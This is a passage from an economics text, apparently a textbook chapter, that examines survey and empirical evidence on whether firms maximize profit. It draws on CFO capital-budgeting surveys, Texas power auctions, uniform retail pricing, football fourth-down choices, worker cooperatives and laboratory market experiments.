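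Two other methods are common. The *internal rate of return* is the discount rate at which the net present value is zero, here about 13 per cent, and the firm compares it with a minimum called the *hurdle rate*. The *payback period* is the time a project takes to return its cost, here 20 months if the money comes in evenly. The payback period doesn't count anything that happens afterwards. A $10,000 van that brought in $10,000 by the end of its first year and then fell apart would pay back sooner than the oven, although its net present value would be −$826.

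Graham and Harvey (2001), in *The theory and practice of corporate finance*, asked chief financial officers how often their firms used each method "when deciding which projects or acquisitions to pursue", on a scale from 0 for never to 4 for always. They approached about 4,440 firms in February 1999, and 392 replied. The replies went to an outside company, which kept them anonymous. About 75 per cent said they always or almost always used net present value, compared with 76 per cent for the internal rate of return and 57 per cent for payback.

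The popularity of net present value was fairly new. Graham and Harvey, in *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?*, a shorter account of the survey, cite a 1977 study of 103 large companies in which fewer than 10 per cent used it as their main method. They also found that it was more common in firms whose chief executive had a business degree. Many firms therefore probably learned the calculation from business schools, rather than simply outlasting rivals that did not use it.

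Graham repeated the question in March 2020. The table shows the percentage of firms that always or almost always used each method. Large firms are those with revenue above $1 billion.

| | Large, 2001 survey | Large, 2020 | Small, 2001 survey | Small, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value | 85 | 77 | 68 | 40 |
| Internal rate of return | 85 | 75 | 69 | 40 |
| Payback | 46 | 64 | 64 | 66 |
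| Number of firms | 161 | 85 | 217 | 376 |

Part of the sharp fall among small firms may come from which firms answered, since "small" covers anything from a workshop to a company with $900 million in revenue. In written comments, small firms mentioned shortages of money, time and financial expertise. Payback makes some sense for them, because a firm that may run out of cash next year has little use for profits that arrive in five years.

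The Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds 1 in 2 Organizations Adjust Hurdle Rates* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of organizations evaluate projects by discounting future cash flows, based on an October 2025 survey of 295 corporate practitioners around the world. That figure includes any use of discounting, whereas Graham's lower numbers include only firms that rely on a method nearly every time, so the difference does not show a recovery.

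### Why firms reject projects that look profitable

Even a firm that computes net present value may not accept every project for which it is positive. Graham found an average hurdle rate of 15 per cent in 2019, while the same firms put their cost of capital at about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent, the oven's net present value is −$246, so the baker would not buy it. In an earlier survey, only about one company in five accepted every project it expected to beat the hurdle rate. In the Association for Financial Professionals survey, 62 per cent of respondents used their cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate and 38 per cent set it higher.

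This apparent failure to seek profit may partly correct another mistake. Firms usually budget from a "base case", which Graham describes as the most likely outcome and not necessarily the average one. Suppose the oven has an 80 per cent chance of bringing in $6,000 a year and a 20 per cent chance of bringing in nothing. The base case is still $6,000, but the average is $4,800, which gives a net present value of −$1,556 at 9 per cent. A baker who applies 15 per cent to the base case rightly rejects the oven. Finance chiefs seem to underestimate bad outcomes. When those in the United States were asked for a level of 2019 revenue that their firms had only a 10 per cent chance of missing, the firms missed it 28 per cent of the time.

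That can't be the whole explanation, because hurdle rates fell by only two or three percentage points over 35 years in which market interest rates fell by about ten. At one company the rate had become a routine. An executive there told Graham that it was treated as "sacred", since a fixed number let mid-level employees make decisions that were consistent with one another. About half of the organizations in the Association for Financial Professionals' survey adjust their rates for volatile markets, political risks or new regulations, but a firm can adjust the rate for a risky project and still leave its standard rate unchanged for a decade.

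### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often stop searching once they find an option that meets a standard, a procedure he later called *satisficing*. Someone selling a house may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. She may lower the price if no offers come, but she never needs to list every possible buyer.

Suppose the baker from the earlier pricing example wants to make at least $145 a day. She tries charging $3.80 a loaf, which earns $138, then $4, which earns $150, and stops. She never discovers that $4.50 would earn $162.50. If she gets used to $150 and starts to want $155, she will search again, find that $4.20 earns $158, and stop.

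Cyert and March built this idea into their 1963 book on the firm. They describe the firm as a coalition whose goals work as targets, and managers look for a new course of action when they miss one. Managers search near the problem first, so when sales fall they start with the sales department. They can pursue conflicting goals by attending to them at different times.

Graham thinks satisficing fits much of what finance chiefs report. They trust their forecasts for only about two years ahead, use simple rules, and keep those that have worked well enough. One told him that the time and staff for a full analysis were "a luxury that is not available". Graham adds that models in which managers maximize but have particular biases can explain some of the same habits.

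Satisficing and maximizing differ less in their goals than the long argument between their supporters suggests. The baker who stops at $150 represents profit and acts on that representation, as Victor does. She differs from him in how long she keeps looking. A baker who stopped looking once every loaf sold by noon would also be satisficing, but her goal would be a proxy for profit.

### Accounts, budgets and bonuses

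A firm can have a profit figure without caring about profit, because outsiders ask for one. Tax offices want to know what the firm earned, banks whether it can repay a loan, and shareholders what the managers did with their money. Marta could bake for years without thinking about profit, but she would probably still have to work it out once a year for the tax office. Outsiders can also decide which figures a firm publishes. According to Graham, only about half of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange reported their sales before a 1934 law required it.

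The accounting figure is only an approximation, because standard accounts do not subtract what the owner's money could have earned elsewhere. If Ines has $100,000 of her own money in the bakery and could have earned 9 per cent on it elsewhere, a reported profit of $5,000 leaves her $4,000 worse off than if she had invested it there.

Many of the companies in Graham's surveys write a five-year plan and budget their spending from its first year or two. Besides the base case, they typically consider a bad outcome, to decide what they would cut, and a good one, to set ambitious targets for staff. They most regret missing their revenue forecast. Among firms that could compare forecast with result, 74 per cent of the large ones and 85 per cent of the small ones put revenue growth among the two misses that mattered most. They may want sales for their own sake, or they may watch revenue because it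 quickly shows how the rest of the plan is going.

A bonus formula gives a manager a reason to care about the figure it uses. Suppose a branch manager of the bakery chain gets $3,000 if the branch makes $40,000 this year. In December she expects it to make $39,000 after a $1,500 mixer repair. If she puts off the repair, the branch makes $40,500 and she gets her bonus, but the mixer breaks in January and costs $4,000. She has pursued the written figure and reduced the profit it was meant to measure. Owners may also deliberately reward sales to influence their rivals.

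Graham found that family firms use net present value less, and that firms use it more when their chief executive's pay depends heavily on the share price. Pay may cause the second difference, or boards that already care about shareholder value may choose both the pay scheme and the method.

### What the law asks of directors

People often say that the law obliges companies to maximize profit. They usually cite a 1919 Michigan case in which the Dodge brothers, shareholders in the Ford Motor Company, sued because Henry Ford was withholding dividends. Ford had talked about cutting car prices and employing more people. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered a large dividend. But it refused to stop Ford's plans to expand, because judges are not business experts.

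Courts have mostly followed that second part of the decision. In 1968 a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the baseball team was losing money because its president would not install floodlights for night games. The president thought night games would be bad for the neighbourhood. An Illinois court declined to interfere without evidence of fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. American judges generally presume that directors who inform themselves and act in good faith are serving the company, a doctrine known as the *business judgment rule*.

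British law has a similar effect. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, while taking into account employees, suppliers, the community and the environment.

Directors have less freedom when they openly reject the shareholders' interest. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling owners had adopted to protect the website's public-service culture. So a board that wants to pay for a park is safer if it records that the park will attract staff and customers in the long run. Because courts will rarely check that forecast, the law encourages directors to write down a profit motive more reliably than it makes them have one.

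### Why urge executives to seek profit?

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) argued that a corporate executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethics. On this view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Friedman did not object to owners spending their own money on aims other than profit, so by his argument Ines may employ her sons, but the manager of a bakery chain may not employ his at the shareholders' expense.

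Friedman's argument seems in tension with his 1953 essay. If competition already removes firms that do not behave as if they maximized profit, there seems little need to tell executives to seek it. Friedman asked whether an executive could get away with spending other people's money, and suggested that shareholders would dismiss him and that customers and employees would leave.

One answer is that firms can survive without maximizing profit. Alchian's criterion for survival is positive profit, and he compares competition to a race that someone wins even if every runner loafs. Suppose the chain could make $600,000 a year and its investors will stay as long as it makes $450,000. Its manager can then spend $150,000 a year on the town park without driving them away. If competition had driven profits down to what investors demand, he would have no money to spare and would not need Friedman's advice.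 On this reading, that advice matters most in companies with little competition or inattentive shareholders, which is also where Friedman's selection argument is weakest.

But Friedman also worried about what executives said. He thought that companies often described ordinary self-interest as social responsibility. A large employer that pays for amenities in a small town, for example, may recruit more easily and lose less to theft. He noted that he could hardly ask executives to give up such profitable hypocrisy, because that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. But he complained that their speeches strengthened the belief that pursuing profit is wicked and invited government control. This part of the essay is compatible with the view that most firms already seek profit.

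The slack answer still weakens the 1953 argument. If firms can survive well short of maximum profit, what they do with the slack depends on what managers, owners and their advisers believe a company is for. Williams (2023) argues in *The Myth of the Friedman Doctrine* that Friedman's view was less original than its reputation suggests, because American policy had treated managers as servants of the shareholders' financial interest since at least the 1930s. He writes that business schools now assign Friedman's essay mostly as an example of what not to think, but that no other comprehensive model of the large corporation has replaced it.

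### What self-report cannot show

Finance chiefs' stated views have moved away from Friedman's. Graham asked them in whose interests a company should be run, on a scale where 0 meant only shareholders and 100 meant only other groups, such as employees and customers. The average answer rose from 31 in 2010 to 41 in 2020. The question asks what a company *should* do, so a finance chief could answer 41 and go on approving the same projects as before. Graham checked public companies' answers only against other statements, their letters to shareholders, and found a correlation of 33 per cent with how often the letters used the word "stakeholder".

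Managers can also disguise their motives in either direction. Friedman described profit-seeking presented as public spirit. Some of Graham's respondents report the reverse, using net present value to justify projects they have already chosen for other reasons. Such calculations show that someone in the firm demands a profit case, but the forecasts may have been adjusted to justify the project.

Anonymity removes some reasons to mislead an interviewer, but people also mislead themselves. In Graham's study, 64 per cent of finance chiefs credited the firm's own actions when revenue beat the forecast, while 62 per cent blamed the market when it fell short. Answers about *why* something happened therefore deserve less trust than answers about which calculation the firm made. Graham and Harvey warn that even answers about calculations are beliefs, which they could not check against what firms did.

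Regular use of net present value does not show that profit is a firm's final goal either, since Ines would run the same numbers on a new oven. Machlup's advice to discuss hypothetical decisions is more useful here, because a hypothetical question can make two aims conflict when ordinary trading does not. Graham asked companies that pay dividends whether they would cut the dividend to fund an attractive project, and what return the project would need. Sixty-one per cent said they would not cut it for any return. A firm that wanted only the highest expected discounted payouts would give up some dividends now for a large enough gain later, unless it could raise the money elsewhere or expected shareholders to punish the cut. Many of these companies could probably borrow, and American firms do fear the market's reaction to a lower dividend, so the answer does not prove that they have another final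 goal. A better question would specify that the firm could not borrow and that its share price would not fall.

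## How closely firms' decisions and survival track profit

An economist can look at what firms do instead of asking their managers what they want. If she knows a firm's costs and how its customers respond to prices, she can calculate the most profitable choice and compare it with the actual one. The baker who priced by full cost, at $4.20 a loaf, made $158 a day, about 97 per cent of the possible $162.50.

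There are at least three ways to explain why she missed the rest. She may not be aiming at profit, perhaps because she likes selling cheap bread to her neighbours. She may want profit but overestimate how many customers a higher price would drive away. Or the economist may have left out a cost. If the baker would have to pay someone $5 a day to work out the better price, $4.20 was the more profitable choice.

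Such comparisons are rare because economists seldom know a firm's costs. They usually infer the costs from the firm's prices by assuming that it maximizes profit, so they can't use those costs to test whether it does.

### Bids in the Texas electricity market

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had data on both the costs and the bids of power companies in Texas. The companies sold most of their electricity through private contracts. Demand never matched the planned supply exactly, so the grid operator ran an auction to cover the difference. About 2 to 5 per cent of the state's electricity was traded there. For each hour, a company submitted a schedule of how much more or less it would generate at each price. The operator then found the price at which the offers met demand, and everyone traded at that price.

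Hortaçsu and Puller studied 35 electricity companies on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003. They used the fuel efficiency of each company's plants and the price of gas or coal to estimate what it cost the company to generate a little more electricity. They subtracted rivals' offers from total demand to find how much the company could have sold at each price. They then calculated its most profitable sale, where marginal revenue equals marginal cost.

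This seems fair to the companies, even though they had to bid before they knew what demand would be. In Hortaçsu and Puller's model, surprises such as a hot evening move a company's demand curve sideways without changing its slope. The company can therefore work out its best price and quantity for each position of the curve and put all these points into one schedule. That schedule earns the most whatever demand turns out to be, so it also has the highest expected profit, and a company should choose it however cautious it is. Alchian's objection to maximizing profit under uncertainty therefore does not apply here.

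Hortaçsu and Puller also tested a crude rule that used only information the companies had when they bid. Under this rule, a company would bid as if its rivals were going to repeat their bids from three days earlier. The average company would have earned $1,193 an hour by following it, compared with $1,204 with the best possible schedule.

The table shows how much several companies could have gained by bidding optimally rather than staying out of the auction, and what share of that gain they captured.

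| Company | Kind | Possible gain per hour | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | Large former monopoly utility | $4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | Municipal utility | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | Large former monopoly utility | $3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | Independent generator | $2,214 | 37% |
| Central Power and Light | Investor-owned utility | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | Independent generator | $2,380 | 6% |

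Two companies did worse than if they had stayed out of the market. Most of the others missed out on profit by setting prices that kept them from trading. On one evening, Guadalupe could have raised or lowered its output, and its marginal cost was $28 per megawatt-hour. But it offered to generate more only if the price reached $33, and to generate less and buy the difference only if the price fell to $11.

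These shares exaggerate how badly the companies ran their whole business, because the auction was a small part of it. Assuming each company did as well as possible on its private contracts, the average company captured about 80 per cent of its total possible profit.

Hortaçsu and Puller think many companies had too little at stake to learn to bid well. One participant told them that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone is about $114 for every hour of the year. Denton's municipal utility could have gained at most $31 an hour, so it would have lost money by hiring traders. Among companies that did their own bidding, those that would have sold more under the best bid schedule captured a larger share of the possible gain, about 9 percentage points more for each additional 100 megawatts.

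The explanation fits Denton better than Guadalupe, which gave up about $2,240 in an average evening hour. Counting only weekdays without congested power lines, that comes to more than $400,000 a year from one hour a day. If Guadalupe gave up similar amounts in a few other hours, a simple bidding operation would have paid for itself fairly quickly.

Some companies probably did not know how much they were losing. Several said that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done, and that Hortaçsu and Puller's calculations gave them useful information. Performance improved by about 10 percentage points a year, which is slow for a market that runs every day. In a follow-up study, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) estimated how well each company reasoned about its rivals' bids. They found that larger companies and those with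 better-educated managers reasoned better. This suggests that ability was part of the problem, although education may also teach managers to care more about profit.

### One price in every store

A supermarket chain can charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. Suppose the bakery chain has two branches, and a loaf costs $2 to make. In the first branch, a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by about 2 per cent, and in the second by about 3 per cent. When this sensitivity *e* is the same at every price, the most profitable price is

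cost × *e* / (*e* − 1),

which is $4 in the first branch and $3 in the second. If each branch sells 100 loaves a day at its best price, the chain earns $300.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price in all their stores, even though customers and competition vary widely from store to store. They estimated demand in each store and calculated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by pricing this way. In the 2017 version, they put the average chain's loss at 7 per cent of its profit.

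The bakery chain's best single price is about $3.50, which earns about $290 a day. The chain loses only about 3 per cent of its profit at that price, although each branch's price is off by 50 cents. Profit changes slowly near its maximum, so a large pricing error can cost little, and managers may not notice the loss in their accounts.

Charging different prices can also reduce profit. If the chain misjudged its customers and charged $3 in the first branch and $4 in the second, it would earn about $262, much less than with a single price. A chain that doubts its estimates for individual stores may therefore be right to charge the same everywhere.

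In the 2017 version, DellaVigna and Gentzkow found more support for the fixed costs of managing many different prices as an explanation than for advertising, collusion between chains or customers' ideas of fairness. The published version emphasizes managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image, which people in the industry often mentioned. Inertia would be a mistake or a way of saving effort, while damage to the brand would be a real cost that the calculation omits.

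The calculation may also omit how rivals respond. A chain known to charge one price nationally cannot easily undercut a local competitor, so the competitor has less reason to cut its own prices. Part of the apparent sacrifice may therefore raise profit, just as Fershtman and Judd's managers earned more for their owners when their contracts discouraged sales.

The chains do seem to pursue profit when they set prices for the whole chain. Chains whose customers are less sensitive to price charge more on average, and the differences between chains are broadly those that would maximize profit in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's model. The chains seem to miss some profit because they rarely set prices store by store.

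### Kicking on fourth down

Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used a decision in American football to test whether competition leads organizations to make the best choices. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. If it has not done so after three, it can kick the ball away, kick for three points if it is close enough, or use its last attempt to try for the remaining yards. Teams face this decision many times under known rules, and they compete hard for players, coaches and spectators.

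Suppose a team early in a game is two yards from the goal line. A kick will almost certainly score 3 points. A try for a touchdown, worth 7 points, succeeds three times in seven, so it also scores 3 on average. But if the try fails, the opponent has the ball two yards from its own goal line, in danger of conceding the next score. Suppose that position is worth 1.5 points to the first team. After any score, the opponent instead receives a kickoff, which is worth about 0.6 points to the opponent.

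- Kick: 3 − 0.6 = 2.4
- Try for the touchdown: 3/7 × (7 − 0.6) + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6

The team should therefore try for the touchdown. Romer estimated what possession is worth at every point on the field. Each value depends on the values of the positions that usually follow, so he solved for all of them together, using records of nearly every regular-season game from 1998 to 2000. Teams rarely go for it on fourth down, so he estimated their chances from third downs. He looked at decisions in the first quarter, when the choice that scores more points on average is usually also the better choice for winning.

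*Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view* quotes Romer's advice that a team should go for it at midfield if it needs five yards or fewer, and ten yards from its own goal line if it needs three or fewer. In his data, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 occasions when he calculated that they should go for it, and almost always kicked when he calculated that they should kick. Romer estimated that a team could win about one more game every three seasons by choosing better.

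Critics have questioned his use of third downs, because defences may play differently on fourth down. His calculation could well be wrong for close decisions, but such errors would less easily explain a pattern this one-sided.

Football coaches may want something other than winning. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) points out that a coach who goes for it on fourth down and fails is easy to blame, while nobody sees the first down he would have made by not punting. A coach who wants to keep his job may therefore punt even when the owner would prefer that he go for it. Alchian thought that following custom protected business managers from blame in the same way.

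Romer also thought coaches might be mistaken. In a passage quoted in A View from the Beach's *Go for it* (2011), he suggests they may want to win but rely on experience and intuition rather than formal analysis. Teams were slow to respond to his article. *What was lost?* mentions no known evidence that coaches changed their decisions after it, but since the late 2010s teams have gone for it much more often. Coaches may have learned that kicking was a mistake, or owners and fans may have learned not to blame coaches who went for it and failed.

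Romer measured the chance of winning, not profit. An owner might earn more from a team that wins less but has a famous player. The study is therefore better evidence that competition can leave clear mistakes in place than that teams do not want money.

### Telling the explanations apart

The circumstances in which a firm falls short of maximum profit can tell us something about its goal. A firm that does not care about profit has no particular reason to choose better when more money is at stake. In Texas, companies with more to gain bid better, which suggests that most of them wanted the money but often found it too hard or too expensive to earn. Hortaçsu and Puller also argue against collusion, technical limits on the plants and dislike of risk as causes of the shortfall. But they can't say for each company whether it sensibly chose to save the cost of better bidding or failed to notice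 what it was losing.

A firm's choices may fit another goal better than they fit profit. Pedro Garcia-del-Barrio and Stefan Szymanski (2009) compared the choices English and Spanish football clubs made between 1994 and 2004 with what clubs would choose if they wanted profit and if they wanted to win. The actual choices were closer to those of clubs that wanted to win. It is unlikely that the clubs were simply overspending on players by mistake, since so many of them would have had to make mistakes that happened to resemble trying to win.

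Telling a firm's mistake from a cost the researcher left out is harder, because the researcher needs to know what the firm believed when it made its choice. Ali Hortaçsu and four colleagues had such evidence in a 2024 study of a large American airline. They estimated demand from the airline's sales and customers' searches, then used its own forecasts to work out the demand it thought it faced. The airline's pricing system combined information from different departments, which was biased in several ways. Correcting one department's bias would have had little effect, but correcting all the biases together would have raised prices.

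The airline study comes closest of these studies to separating the explanations. It shows the airline using an explicit forecast to set prices, and it finds errors in both the forecast and how the airline used it. Still, making the departments cooperate might cost too much. The study also covers only one firm. The studies of shops and football teams cover many, but they have no comparable record of what the decision-makers believed.

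### How strongly markets select

Productivity varies so much within industries that competition cannot be quickly removing firms that keep making such mistakes. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 1.9 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is above five.

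A plant also tends to keep 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next. A bakery that is 30 per cent less productive than average will probably be 18 to 24 per cent less productive than average the next year, and 2 to 10 per cent less after five years if it survives. Some of this recovery comes from measurement error, and some from bakeries that improve. An experiment with Indian textile firms later showed that better management can raise productivity without any firm closing.

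A low-productivity plant may still be profitable. Suppose two bakers, Marta and Victor, each spend $100 a day. Victor makes 50 loaves and sells them for $2.60 each, while Marta makes 40 and sells them for $3.50 each because her shop is by the station. Victor is more productive, but he makes a profit of $30 and Marta makes $40. If competition drives out the less profitable bakery, Victor's will close even though it is the more productive one.

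Most earlier research could not separate plants' efficiency from the prices they charged, because it measured output in dollars. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) used separate data on prices and quantities for American plants making eleven fairly uniform products, including white bread, concrete and ice. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so measuring output in dollars hid part of their advantage. Both efficiency and strong demand helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

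This supports Alchian's choice of realized profit as the selection criterion. But it also makes survival weaker evidence of good management, because a plant can have strong demand just because its founder was lucky in choosing a location. Foster and colleagues also found that new plants charged less than established ones, which made the new plants look less efficient than they were.

Efficient new plants grow slowly. In *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2011) found that new plants were technically as efficient as their established competitors but much smaller. The size gap took well over a decade to close, perhaps because a plant needs time to build up its customers. Blume and Easley's firms grow as fast as their owners reinvest, but a real firm also needs customers, so a bakery can have the money for a second oven long before it can sell the extra bread.

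Competition may make an industry more productive without removing many firms. Backus (2014) tried to separate Vromen's two processes, selection and learning, in the ready-mixed concrete industry. Concrete is a useful case because trucks cannot carry it far before it sets, so each area has its own market. In the version published in 2020, he found no evidence that more competitive markets removed more of the unproductive plants or moved more customers to the productive ones. Competition seemed to make the plants themselves more productive, which points to learning more than to selection.

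### Firms without ordinary profit-seeking owners

If firms need owners who want profit to perform well, firms without such owners should perform worse. The Texas auction is a small test of this, because several cities and customer-owned cooperatives bid alongside commercial companies. After allowing for size and equipment, Hortaçsu and Puller found that municipal utilities did 2.5 to 4.8 percentage points better than investor-owned ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Independent generators, whose owners presumably wanted profit, did worst. The larger customer-owned cooperatives captured between 3 and 25 per cent of their possible gains.

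A city has a reason to make money from its power station, since it can use the profit to keep taxes or electricity bills low. Bryan's utility may therefore have considered profit as carefully as Calpine did. This means the comparison tests whether anyone has to want profit for private gain, but not whether anyone has to pursue it at all.

Foundations control some companies, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no owners, so nobody can get rich by selling it, and it usually gives money to causes such as research. In 2004, Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose reported that Danish listed companies controlled by foundations performed at least as well financially as others.

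Foundation-owned companies also seem to last longer. In a widely quoted comparison of Danish companies by Thomsen and his colleagues, about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of others. They also tend to borrow less, which fits Dutta and Radner's prediction that firms that pay their owners less in order to be safer will make up a growing share of the survivors.

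But founders choose which companies to give to a foundation, and they are unlikely to give away one that is about to fail. Suppose one company in ten survives for 40 years and the risk of failure is the same every year. About 32 per cent of companies then survive their first 20 years, and about 32 per cent of those survive the next 20. If founders gave companies to foundations only when the companies were 20 years old, about 32 per cent of foundation-owned companies would reach 40, even if foundations did nothing to help. The difference between 32 and 10 per cent would come entirely from when founders made the gift. Founders probably also choose companies with better prospects than others of the same age, which would widen the difference.

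Worker cooperatives provide a sharper test, because their members may have a reason to run the business differently. In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward considered a cooperative that maximizes income per member. Suppose a bakery with *L* members makes 160√*L* loaves a day, pays $1,200 in rent and other overheads, and keeps $3 from each loaf after paying for ingredients. Income per member is highest with 25 members, who each earn $48. If the bakery keeps $5 a loaf, income per member is highest with 9 members, who each earn about $133. If the margin rose from $3 to $5, then, members who cared only about their own income would want 16 colleagues to leave. A profit-maximizing firm that paid a fixed wage would respond to the same increase by hiring more people.

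Real cooperatives do not seem to behave like either of these. Ben Craig and John Pencavel studied plywood mills in the American Northwest, some of them worker-owned. When conditions changed, the cooperatives were more likely than ordinary mills to adjust pay and less likely to adjust employment. Members apparently cared about keeping one another in work, as Ines cares about keeping her sons in work.

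This difference in goals does not appear to make cooperatives fail sooner. Gabriel Burdín (2014) found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay were about 29 per cent less likely to close in a given period than similar conventional firms. If a tenth of conventional firms closed each year, about 35 per cent would last ten years, compared with about 48 per cent of worker-managed firms.

Cooperatives' reported profits are harder to compare with those of other firms. A cooperative can pay its surplus to members as wages, so it may show no profit even when business is good. It can also survive a bad year by cutting its members' pay, which is more difficult for a conventional firm. Its survival then depends partly on how much pay members are willing to give up.

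People also choose whether to form a cooperative. Those who do may be unusually committed, or may work in trades where members can easily check each other's effort. Burdín could compare firms of similar size in the same industries, but he could not compare cooperatives with the conventional firms their founders would otherwise have started.

Since cooperatives survive so well, they may be rare because few are founded. A founder who builds a successful bakery can sell it for many years' worth of profit. She usually can't if she starts it as a cooperative, so fewer people have a financial reason to open one, and outside investors have less reason to help it grow.

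## Experiments on firms and in laboratory markets

In an experiment, unlike in a comparison of cooperatives with other firms, the researcher can decide who gets which goal, information or advice.

### Markets with random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether a market needs traders who try to make money. They replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random offers in a *double auction*, a market in which buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices. Two traders make a deal when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. The only restriction was that no program could buy for more than the good was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. That restriction was enough to bring *allocative efficiency*, the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves, close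 to 100 per cent.

For example, suppose two bakers each want a sack of flour, which is worth $10 to one and $6 to the other. Three millers can each supply one sack, at costs of $2, $5 and $8. The largest possible total gain is $9, and the market reaches it whenever the two lowest-cost millers sell, whichever baker each sells to.

Suppose that a randomly chosen baker and miller meet, repeatedly, until no more deals are possible. The baker bids a random amount between zero and her value, and the miller asks a random price between his cost and $12. The miller with a cost of $8 can sell only to the first baker, and they agree in 5 per cent of their meetings, compared with 32 per cent when that baker meets the miller with the lowest cost. Both bakers have therefore usually bought their flour before the $8 miller can sell any, and the market achieves about 96 per cent of the possible gains on average.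 If all five traders instead named random prices between zero and $12, each miller would be equally likely to sell, and the average would fall to 67 per cent.

According to the economist Marco LiCalzi, people used Gode and Sunder's result to argue that the market can make up for the limits of individual reasoning. Becker had made a similar argument about random choosers with budgets. But the result depends on the rules of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's simulations, each deal cancelled all other offers, and the programs then drew new ones. LiCalzi and Paolo Pellizzari showed in 2008 that without this rule, avoiding losses was not enough to make the market efficient. Price ceilings can also change the results of laboratory markets, even when they are above the competitive price and should make no difference. In *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003), Gode and Sunder used random traders to explain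 why. Such a ceiling still rules out some of the high offers that these traders would make.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that prices also depend on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. Suppose every baker values a sack of flour at $10 and any number of millers can supply one for $2. Competition among millers who wanted customers would push the price down to about $2. In the random meetings described above, if each pair splits the difference between bid and asking price, the average price is $6. All the flour reaches bakers who value it at more than it cost, so the market is efficient even though the average price is far above the competitive price.

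The programs also had more of a goal than "zero intelligence" suggests. A baker who has $50 but refuses to pay $12 for a sack worth $10 to her has compared the price with the value. Each of Gode and Sunder's programs likewise avoided losses by using a figure for its own value or cost, which is a crude representation of profit. Gode and Sunder described this restriction as discipline imposed by the market. Real markets do eventually bankrupt millers who keep selling below cost, but in the simulations the restriction applied from the first trade. The simulations therefore support the claim that a market can work well without anyone maximizing profit, but not that it can do so when traders ignore profit altogether.

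### Copying the winner

People who want profit may seek it in different ways. In the theory of relative profit, copying the highest earner drives the price down to cost, while choosing the best reply to rivals' output keeps it higher. In 1999, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested whether the information people see affects which method they use.

They ran 30 markets, each with four players who chose outputs for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If every player chose the best reply to the others, total output would be 79.2. If price equalled cost, it would be 99. The players would earn the most together by making 49.5. Six markets had each kind of information:

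| What players knew besides their own results | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Demand, costs and the rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand, costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing else | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that conditions were constant and the same for all | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit only | 138.9 |

The fourth average leaves out one market in which a player chose the maximum output, or close to it, in nearly every late round. In the last group, players lost money in almost every round, and the experimenters suspected that some had not understood the situation.

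The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because both groups knew enough to calculate a best reply, but only the second could also see how much each rival earned. The second group produced more. If four players made 82.6 units in every round, each would earn about 340 a round. At 91.6 units, each would earn only about 170. Seeing rivals' earnings therefore seems to have cut the players' own profit by about half.

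Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, added another way of learning from rivals. Players could follow an "exemplary" firm, whose output would benefit everyone most if all the firms copied it. Suppose three bakeries have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. They make 2, 3 and 4 units, so the price is 3 and they earn 6, 9 and 12. The baker who makes 3 could respond in three ways:

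- If she copies the most profitable bakery, she will make 4. If all three make 4, nobody earns anything.
- If she follows the exemplary bakery, she will make 2. If all three make 2, each earns 12.
- If she expects her rivals to make 6 between them again, her best reply is to keep making 3. If all three make 3, each earns 9.

Offerman and his colleagues gave groups of three players one of three kinds of information, each meant to encourage one of these responses. The results largely matched their predictions. But several similar experiments from those years differed in their details and reached conflicting conclusions, so we should not assume that people always copy the winner when they can see who it is.

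Copying may also be temporary. In 2015, Huck and three colleagues published an experiment in which groups of two or three played 1,200 four-second rounds. Output was very competitive in the first 50 rounds, as in the earlier studies, but the players then learned to restrict it and raise their profits. In later experiments of similar length, markets with four or more firms did not become collusive.

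The goals of the players who copied are hard to infer from their outputs alone. A player who wants only profit may copy the highest earner because she thinks that output is more profitable. Another may copy even though she knows it will lower her own profit, because she hates to come second. Both would raise output, but only the second has relative profit as a goal.

### Choosing a manager's goal

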